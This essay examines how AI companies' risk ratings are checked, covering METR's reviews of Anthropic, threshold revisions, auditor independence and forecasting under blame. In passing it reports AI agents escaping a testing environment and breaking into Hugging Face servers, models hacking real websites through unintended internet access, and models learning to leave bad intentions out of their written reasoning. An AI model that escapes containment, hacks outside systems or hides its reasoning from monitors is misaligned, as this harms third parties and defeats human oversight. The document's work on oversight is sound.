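METR accepted Anthropic's rating mainly because of evidence from outside the risk report. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if Anthropic's original report had been its only evidence.

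Anthropic's judgment does well under outcome accountability, which is based on whether the judgment was right, but badly under process accountability, which is based on how it was reached. Being right about this model is weak evidence that the company judges risk well, because an assessor who called every model safe would also have been right.

METR also found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, which a better survey would not have filled. Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other dangerous fields, but gave no evidence that AI research would be automated first. It also considered only whether a model could replace researchers entirely, though progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the experiments and engineering while people chose the direction.

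### What happens when a company is unsure

The verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 mattered less in practice than its wording suggests. A model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold needed a level of security that Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic wasn't sure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it decided to write a report to that standard anyway. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought the company was right to release the model but was alarmed that the decision had come to depend on a staff survey. Mowshowitz added that every other company's system was worse.

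OpenAI responded differently to a similar doubt in August 2026. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached a "critical" level of cyberattack ability, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. In early September, OpenAI said the model had reached that level. It still planned a broad release, but would at first limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

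OpenAI therefore delayed a product because of doubt, while Anthropic produced an extra document and went ahead with its release. One decision from each company, about different dangers, can't show which has the more careful procedure. But the two responses create different incentives for assessors. If doubt can delay a launch, the company is less likely to release something dangerous by mistake, but an assessor who expresses doubt can set colleagues' work back by months and cost the company a great deal of money. Assessors can admit doubt much more easily when it leads only to another document.

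### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Critics charge that AI companies rewrite their thresholds when a model is about to cross them, and Anthropic's actions in February 2026 give this charge some support. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, the company expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross its AI R&D-4 threshold. On 24 February, it published a new policy without that threshold. Williams and Freund report that the replacement threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic had previously used this ability to define the next threshold up, AI R&D-5. The company also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low.

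Anthropic gave two main reasons for the new policy. If it paused while its rivals carried on, less careful companies might take the lead. The old thresholds also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed them, because crossing could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, and that reluctance might mislead the public about the risk. Williams and Freund largely agreed with this justification, and in particular thought the problem with rivals was real. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave promises in place that it would not keep, but they worried that Anthropic would set its own goals and judge its own progress.

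Anthropic has admitted that the old thresholds discouraged candour. This is also a reason to trust its earlier judgments less, because the people who made them worked under that incentive. The incentive was probably weak for Claude Opus 4.6, since the company already had one of the two required safeguards and was writing the other. It would have been much stronger for a threshold that could have forced a pause.

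Anthropic also changed the threshold for one of its biology tests. Experts with doctorates used the model to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. For Claude Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, saying that it had consulted experts and considered the new figure closer to the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory. The group using the new model averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect the result. It could affect later results, because an average of three failures, for example, would no longer count as a warning sign.

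The reason for this change may well be sound. But companies have most reason to re-examine a threshold when a model is close to crossing it, so they will tend to find and correct the thresholds that were too strict. They have less reason to re-examine a threshold that was too lax, because no model seems close to it. The thresholds will therefore drift upwards even if every correction is honest. A company could avoid this by reviewing all of its thresholds on a fixed date, including those no model is close to crossing.

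By August 2026, Anthropic had reworded two of its thresholds again. Mowshowitz thought the new wording for automated research was acceptable but worried that the wording for new biological weapons had become too narrow, because it covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. More generally, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. This may lead to sensible decisions, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But it also means that outsiders can no longer predict what a company will do from its published rules, and that a company in a hurry can easily persuade itself that a crossing does not count.

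Anthropic has at least become more open about its doubts. In the August report, it judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research, the point at which it thinks self-improving AI could become a problem. But it said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

### Facts the assessors may not have had

A careful internal review can still miss a failure elsewhere in the company. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the protections it listed included filters that block dangerous conversations as they happen. In August, the company disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters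 off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

The gap may have added little risk, since these people were contractors rather than anonymous members of the public. But it was open when Anthropic made its February rating. If the assessors did not know about it, holding them accountable for their reasoning would not have helped, because they would have reasoned carefully from the false assumption that the protections were fully switched on.

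Mowshowitz gives a second example. Part of Anthropic's case for low risk in August was that its monitoring would catch a model that behaved dangerously. But in 141,006 test runs, models had had unintended access to the internet, and in three incidents they had hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when problems at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic concedes several such objections in the August report without changing its conclusions. In Tetlock's theory, that would be defensive bolstering if Anthropic had settled on the conclusions first, although people can also admit a weakness in an argument and reasonably judge it too small to matter.

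### What staff say in private

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company's published statements understate how worried its staff are. He wrote in a post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

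If senior staff privately think the risk is higher than their company says publicly, conformity with their views may raise an assessor's estimate, although outsiders tend to assume that conformity lowers it. The pressure to lower the estimate would come later, when the company chooses words for customers, investors and journalists. An internal draft would then be a better guide than the published report to what the company believes.

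Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He left before his shares vested, so he had little financial reason to exaggerate. This shows that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he worried a company under pressure to race might start to "skip steps in the oversight process".

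In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, because researchers had found them difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

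Two dozen sources are not a random sample of thousands of employees, and people with grave worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. Their fears also do not directly contradict the published ratings. Anthropic's August rating of "low" covered the models it had in July and took account of one unreleased model. An employee could accept that rating and still think the next model is too dangerous to release.

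Both companies responded to Mills without disputing that their staff were worried. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security. It added that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". A company therefore still needs to judge a model's risks accurately even if it decides not to release it.

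## What makes an outside reviewer's check worth having?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, but they chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories and followed the results for two years. AI companies that invite outsiders to check their risk reports also have to decide who selects and pays the reviewer. In addition, they have to decide what the reviewer may see and who can stop publication.

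### The Gujarat experiment

Half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by being accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 6% of readings. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

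Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more honestly under the new rules than at the factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The fixed fee may have helped simply because factories often paid too little to cover a proper measurement.

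The lesson applies best to facts that someone can check twice. An engineer can go back to a chimney with the same instrument, but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe. Still, a risk report depends on many facts that outsiders could check, such as a model's test scores or whether a safety filter was running. A second team could repeat a random sample of these checks. Since the original assessors wouldn't know which ones would be repeated, they would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

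AI companies shouldn't expect the same 80% improvement. Many of Gujarat's auditors were reporting false readings, but there is no comparable evidence that reviewers of AI risk reports invent their findings. Gujarat also had a regulator that received the audits and could punish factories.

### Bias in honest reviewers

A reviewer can be biased without lying. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006) argue that accountants seldom decide to deceive anyone, but drift into it through what the paper calls moral seduction. An accountant who hopes to keep a client gives it the benefit of the doubt on something small. The next year, a slightly larger problem is harder to object to because doing so would cast doubt on the earlier approval. The accountant looks harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence, and sincerely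 feels impartial throughout.

This resembles defensive bolstering, but it happens over years. If Moore and colleagues are right, the threat of punishment will do little, because people who believe they are honest don't expect anyone to catch them cheating. Removing their reasons for wanting a particular answer would be more effective. The argument draws on psychology experiments and the history of American accounting, so it is less direct evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

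METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. During the earlier ones, its staff shared a Slack channel with Anthropic's staff, exchanged drafts with them and dropped some objections after private explanations. Those conversations probably made the reviews more accurate, but they also carried a risk, because METR's staff got to know people at Anthropic whom they might not want to disappoint.

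### Who selects the reviewer

Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires them to have experience in testing for dangerous abilities and a reason to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic must consult its board about the choice and get approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, its oversight body.

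Approval is weaker than random assignment, because a company can get a favourable review from an honest reviewer. Suppose five experts would put a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%. Choosing one at random gives an estimate of 4% on average. A company that has read their earlier work can pick the expert it expects to give the lowest estimate and get 1%, and the Trust might find nothing wrong with that person's qualifications.

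Random assignment of reviewers is harder to arrange for AI than for factories, since few organisations have the necessary skills or can protect the secrets involved. A reviewer who knows a company well also asks better questions. As a compromise, the Trust could approve three or four reviewers and draw one by lot for each section of a report.

Anthropic must complete a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so an assessor who wrongly concludes that it hasn't could also remove the obligation to let an outsider check that conclusion. METR's reviews so far have gone beyond this minimum, since Anthropic had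 not judged any of the models to be over the threshold.

The Trust can close this gap. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave it the power to request outside reviews and a say over who conducts them. But the Trust had not requested one for the August risk report when Mowshowitz wrote about the report and urged the Trust to request one next time. METR reviewed two sections of the report without a request, so one might have seemed unnecessary.

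However, METR's *Updates* lists reviews only of the sections on misalignment and automated research. For the February report, METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where it says it lacks expertise. Those sections relied on the safety filters, which at the time were not running on the contractors' platforms. A specialist who asked for a list of everywhere the filters were running might have found the gap. The Trust could request such a review without waiting for the company to offer it.

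### Who pays

Donors pay for METR's work. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donor funding works much like the central pool in Gujarat, because METR doesn't lose a fee if its review is harsh.

METR does accept significant free access to the companies' models. A company could also refuse to work with it again, which might hurt METR more than losing a fee, since it can't examine an internal model without permission. Anthropic's policy warns against reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies, but almost no organisation is that dependent.

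Some of METR's donors give specifically to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, and a reviewer might also exaggerate a risk to please donors like these. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's low risk ratings, which is evidence against this. A levy on all large AI companies, paid into a fund that a public body controls, would be closer to Gujarat's pool and would depend less on what donors care about.

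### What the reviewer may see

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how much a review can depend on the company's own answers. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR also read the full report and an internal critique of it, and asked for more detail on five subjects.

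METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to leave it out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had read only the finished report would probably have accepted Anthropic's first answer.

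Private answers can also expose weak experiments. In a March review of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reports that Anthropic's scan for rewards that might encourage the model to seek power had failed on 4% of its training tasks. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The flaws had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but thought it slightly more likely that the company's other experiments had undetected problems.

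But METR could not directly verify some of what it heard, including Anthropic's 2025 estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer model.

METR got more direct evidence in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. In separate exercises, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and another joined a researcher from Redwood Research to do the same at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses at both companies. These exercises come closest to Gujarat's repeat measurements, because the reviewers collected their own evidence instead of judging the company's.

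### Staff who can speak to reviewers

Documents record what a company believes about itself, so a reviewer also needs to hear from people who might know if those beliefs are wrong. In 2025, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

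A single interview is a weak check. Suppose one in ten of the relevant staff knows about a problem that the documents leave out. A reviewer who interviews ten randomly chosen staff has a 65% chance of reaching at least one person who knows. If half of the people who know are afraid to speak, the chance of hearing about the problem falls to 40%.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which may have given other staff a reason to be afraid. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

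Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter from the three researchers, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

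Both accounts could be partly true. People can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce a real rule more readily against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI has not said exactly what the three did, so outsiders can't tell how serious their conduct was.

That uncertainty may make other employees less open with METR. If they read that a colleague lost his job over how he spoke to METR, and can't find out what he did wrong, they have good reason to tell METR as little as possible. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

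Companies have secrets to protect, so they should settle the rules on what staff can share before a review starts. A company could give named staff written permission to discuss particular subjects with the reviewer, without a manager present, and appoint someone to decide quickly whether the reviewer can see a document when that is unclear. Anthropic already promises to protect staff who report suspected violations of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. But an employee on a private call with a reviewer also needs to know which technical details are safe to mention.

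### Who can stop publication

Anthropic had the power to veto METR's reviews of March and May 2026 entirely, but did not. The table compares the terms of those reviews with the terms of METR's first review and the report on four companies.

| Publication | Could a company stop it? | Changes for confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Anthropic checked the text, on the informal understanding that it would look only for leaks | None |
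| March 2026 review | Yes | METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 review | Yes | None |
| Frontier Risk Report | No, but any company could withdraw before approving the use of its private information | Companies could redact or anonymise their information |

A company's veto over publication can distort what readers learn even if every published review is honest. Suppose 40 out of 100 reviews would be seriously critical and companies block half of those. Readers then see 80 reviews, and only a quarter of them are seriously critical. They could correct for this if they knew that 20 reviews were missing. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was conducting each of the 2026 reviews, so people could have noticed if one never appeared.

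The Frontier Risk Report ended the companies' right of approval but let them withdraw silently. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell from this whether a fifth withdrew after seeing its private results.

METR also acknowledges that wanting to keep good relationships with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but if Moore and colleagues are right, its staff can't easily judge how much those relationships swayed them.

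Anthropic's current policy promises reviewers more freedom. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review. Anthropic can change this policy with its board's approval, so reviewers would be safer with the same promise in a contract.

METR has found an easy way to show whether a company has talked it out of its criticisms. An earlier draft of its 2025 review of Anthropic's report contained 23 objections, six of them significant, while the published version had 12, three of them significant. The number could have fallen because Anthropic improved its report or because METR softened its view. In 2026, METR began publishing two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it first received it and one that takes account of the company's revisions, and explaining how they differ.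 For the February report, METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review.

A late review can be almost as unhelpful as a blocked one. METR officially began work on the February report's section on automated research on 6 March and published its review on 8 May. The review did not apply to a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, but it can send them the report up to a week after the board receives it. By then the chief executive has approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, which would give reviewers a better chance of influencing the decision.

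### What state laws require

Companies have agreed to all these reviews voluntarily, but three American states are making some outside scrutiny compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027, and incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

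Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

Incident reports give forecasters of AI risk some of the outcomes they usually lack. With them, an official could compare a company's "low" rating with what happened over the following year. New York's shorter deadline will bring reports sooner, though a company may not understand an incident after three days. A company can report only the incidents it notices, but an auditor who examines its records might find incidents it missed.

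California also protects whistleblowers. Its protections cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so a researcher could have more protection when reporting a danger to the attorney general than when describing it to a reviewer the company invited.

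The value of the Illinois audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on what the auditors check. If the companies choose and pay them, the audits will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old system. Anthropic's yearly outside check covers its procedures but not whether its conclusions were sound. An auditor with the same scope could confirm that a company had surveyed its staff as planned without checking whether the survey was any good.

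## How does blame shape the forecasts of government advisers?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics blamed American intelligence agencies for missing the warning signs. After the invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction, critics blamed the agencies for seeing a threat that wasn't there. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency that has just missed a threat starts to warn more readily, which produces false alarms. Critics then blame it for the false alarms, so it warns less readily until it misses another threat.

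### How blame sets the threshold for a warning

Suppose an adviser believes that a threat has probability p and must either issue a warning or keep quiet. Call the blame for a false alarm F and the blame for a missed threat M. The adviser expects blame of (1 − p)F from warning and pM from keeping quiet. An adviser who only wants to avoid blame therefore warns when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means when

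p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss brings nine times as much blame as a false alarm, advisers minimize their expected blame by warning whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two errors bring equal blame, the threshold is 50%. Tetlock and Mellers cite an account in which Vice President Dick Cheney considered even a 1% chance of missing weapons of mass destruction in Iraq intolerable. By the same formula, a 1% threshold suits someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

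The table is based on one adviser who assesses 300 possible threats. The adviser gives 100 of them a 2% chance of being real, 100 a 20% chance and 100 a 60% chance, and is perfectly calibrated, so 82 of the threats are real.

| Blame for a miss | Warns above | Real threats caught | Real threats missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for a false alarm | 50% | 60 | 22 | 40 |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 80 | 2 | 120 |
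| 99 times as much | 1% | 82 | 0 | 218 |

The adviser has the same knowledge in every row. An agency that went from 22 misses to two would have done so only by tripling its false alarms, though it might seem to have learned from its failures. To reduce both errors at once, it would have to get better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. Tetlock and Mellers argue that blaming agencies alternately for misses and false alarms distracts them from that work.

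Fear of blame also encourages advisers to use vague language. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical forecast, which says that North Korea will "quite likely" go on making threats, but that a new leader might turn sharply towards either confrontation or conciliation. Its writer could claim to have been right whether North Korea attacked Seoul, reformed its economy or did nothing new.

### Leaving the decision to ministers

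Tetlock and Mellers want analysts to report probabilities and receive scores that penalise overestimates and underestimates equally. Politicians would then decide which error they fear more. An adviser who believes 20% gets the best expected score by reporting 20%, whatever F and M are. A minister who thinks a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm will act at 20%, while one who thinks the errors are equally bad will wait. If the adviser had only issued a warning, neither minister could tell whether the adviser thought the threat was likely or just feared the blame for missing it.

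Tetlock and Mellers also suggest offering politicians scores weighted by how much they care about each error. A crude version of this would bring the pressure back. If an adviser's squared error counted nine times as much whenever the event happened, the best report for someone who believed p would be

9p ÷ (9p + 1 − p).

If the weights were applied to the adviser's score, an adviser who believed the probability was 10% would report 50%. Applying them only to the minister's decision is safer.

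Politicians may not want this responsibility. As Tetlock and Mellers point out, few would admit to accepting any chance of missing a radiological bomb attack on an American city, although refusing to accept any would mean putting up with constant false alarms. The public may blame the adviser anyway. If an attack happens after a 10% forecast, many people will think the forecast was wrong, even if attacks follow exactly one in ten such forecasts. An adviser with a long record of scored forecasts could answer them, but intelligence agencies seldom keep one.

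### A scored record from Canada

Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior officials on events abroad, kept the numerical probabilities its analysts gave to their forecasts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 of these analysts made between 2005 and 2011. One analyst gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged whether the predicted events had happened.

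The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for someone who always forecast the average frequency. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The typical forecast was about 11 percentage points too cautious on harder questions and four points on easier ones. Analysts were also more cautious on questions that mattered more to policymakers.

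This caution did limited damage, since perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.058. Mandel and Barnes removed most of the error with a simple conversion table that, for instance, turned 75% into 90% and 25% into 10%. They warn other agencies not to copy the table without first studying their own forecasts. Policymakers who had already learned to read an agency's forecasts as too timid might also correct the converted forecasts a second time.

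Mandel and Barnes suspect that accountability caused the caution. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, and they knew the possible consequences of a mistake on an important question. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions, but these analysts were less so. In the magazine Policy Options, the researchers attribute this to pressure to get the hard calls right. But they could not test the explanation because they had no comparison group of analysts who answered to nobody. Advice from managers and colleagues may also have made the forecasts more accurate.

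Two other results suggest that the analysts were not simply avoiding blame. They seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, the range that a forecaster worried about blame might be expected to favor. Their average forecast was also within one percentage point of the actual frequency of events. This close match doesn't rule out ping-pong, because an "event" in this study could be reassuring, such as a threat failing to appear.

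The analysts may have done well because their questions were easy. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, note that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and that on more than half of the questions the analysts were almost certain and were right. They compare this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, which rarely changes. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' success. Neither study shows how well such analysts would forecast a danger ten years away.

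The analysts left the numbers out of their finished reports, so policymakers never saw them. 16% of the forecasts had no numbers at all, because the analysts had used words such as "could" and "might" that were too vague to convert. The agency could use the numbers it had to check its own calibration, but its readers still had to guess what the words meant.

### Prosecution after an earthquake

The threat of prison can make failing to warn of a disaster far worse for an adviser than raising a false alarm. On 6 April 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila after months of small tremors. A government commission had met six days earlier to assess the danger. In October 2012, a court sentenced six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, to six years in prison, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists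 Win Manslaughter Appeal*. Physics World reported that prosecutors had asked for four years.

According to Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial* (2013), Judge Marco Billi found that the advisers had ignored relevant studies and joined a "media operation" to reassure the public, which led many residents to stay indoors when they would normally have gone outside. He agreed that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, and the court did not punish them for failing to do so. In principle, Billi was judging their process, but there would probably have been no trial without the earthquake.

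In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a notice from INGV, the country's geophysics institute. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015). Prosecutors had argued that his reassuring statements persuaded people to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake.

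The reassurance may have been reasonable. PNSN, an earthquake-monitoring network in the American Pacific Northwest, published a defence of the scientists that put a resident's chance of dying in the next 24 hours at less than 1 in 100,000, even in the weakest buildings. By its estimate, the danger was a hundred to a thousand times too small to justify an evacuation. But the right threshold depends on how disruptive the precaution is. Someone who doesn't mind spending a night in the car may want to do so at a much lower risk than would justify emptying a hospital. If the commission had published a probability, residents could have decided for themselves which precautions to take.

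Three months after the convictions, tremors shook the Garfagnana valley in Tuscany. Local authorities advised thousands of people to sleep in cars or emergency shelters, and staff evacuated hospitals and care homes, but no major earthquake followed. In the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013), the head of Italy's civil protection department describes this alarmism as "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, said that scientists who put a risk between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they thought it was closer to zero.

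Maffini gave no measurements to support this, and the scientists may not have caused the Garfagnana alarm. The president of the geophysics institute thought something had gone wrong as the scientists' assessment passed between levels of government. According to the BBC, the night's events escalated from a single council tweet telling residents to sleep away from home.

The same valley had an earlier false alarm in January 1985, when people left their homes after a televised alert and no earthquake came. Critics accused the civil protection service of spreading alarm (Blitz Quotidiano, 2013). Italian officials were thus criticized for a false alarm in 1985, for reassurance in 2009 and for another false alarm in 2013. It looks as if they overcorrected each time, but three episodes in 28 years are too few to establish that each led to the next. The later acquittals may not have made scientists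 much bolder, since Maffini thought the trial had frightened them more than the verdict had.

### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

Giving advisers more independence from politicians might protect them from blame. In their National Academies chapter, Tetlock and Mellers discuss whether intelligence agencies should have as much independence as the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Too little independence could turn analysts into flatterers, and too much could lead them to write only for each other. But independent officials still have reputations to protect, and the Federal Reserve's history shows how they behave when outsiders can read what they said.

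Staff at the Federal Reserve had taped the meetings of its rate-setting committee (the FOMC) since the 1970s, and members believed that the recordings were later erased. In October 1993, members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later applied the same rule to new meetings. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used this unexpected change to study how publicity affected the discussions in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*.

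Hansen and colleagues used software to analyse what 19 members said between 1989 and 1997. They compared newer members with veterans, because models of reputation predict that people who still have to prove themselves will react more strongly to publicity. Simply comparing meetings before and after 1993 would have been misleading, because the economy changed too. Members prepared for the first main part of each meeting, on the state of the economy. In the second part, on interest rates, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, gave his view first.

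The table shows how newer members changed compared with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience. The percentages are relative to the committee's average before the change.

| What newer members did | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers they mentioned | 48% more | 78% more |
| Questions they asked | No clear change | 52% fewer |
| Separate statements they made | No clear change | 34% fewer |
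| Topics they raised | Less like their colleagues' | More like their colleagues' |

Newer members seem to have prepared more thoroughly once they knew the public would read their words, but they also participated less in the debate after Greenspan had spoken. When the researchers repeated the analysis with an invented date in 1990, they found almost none of these changes, which makes it less likely that newer members were already changing in these ways.

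The evidence that newer members also disagreed with Greenspan less is weaker. Hansen and colleagues found a small drop when they used software to estimate disagreement from the topics these members raised. When they instead used disagreements that earlier researchers had identified by reading the transcripts, the difference was not statistically clear.

Hansen and colleagues think better preparation probably outweighed conformity, because other members, particularly Greenspan, took up more of the newer members' topics after 1993. But the newer members could have become more influential without being right. The study measured what members talked about, not whether their forecasts or decisions improved.

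Votes also became more uniform. The committee's Washington-based governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993 and only four from 1994 to 2013 (Calomiris, 2020). Calomiris argues that members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. If so, a published record can make advisers look more united than they are.

### Official advice on AI

Advice on AI can also err in either direction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, warns policymakers against both underestimating fast-growing abilities and overreacting to advances that may have little practical effect. But it gives few probabilities to help ministers weigh one error against the other.

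Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. AI progress could stall, slow down, continue rapidly, or accelerate until AI matches or exceeds humans in most or all abilities. They call all four "plausible" and give no probabilities. A writer who gives acceleration a 5% chance and one who gives it 40% could both agree to that wording. If acceleration happens, the second writer will have given it eight times the probability that the first did, but readers won't know that anyone gave it 40%.

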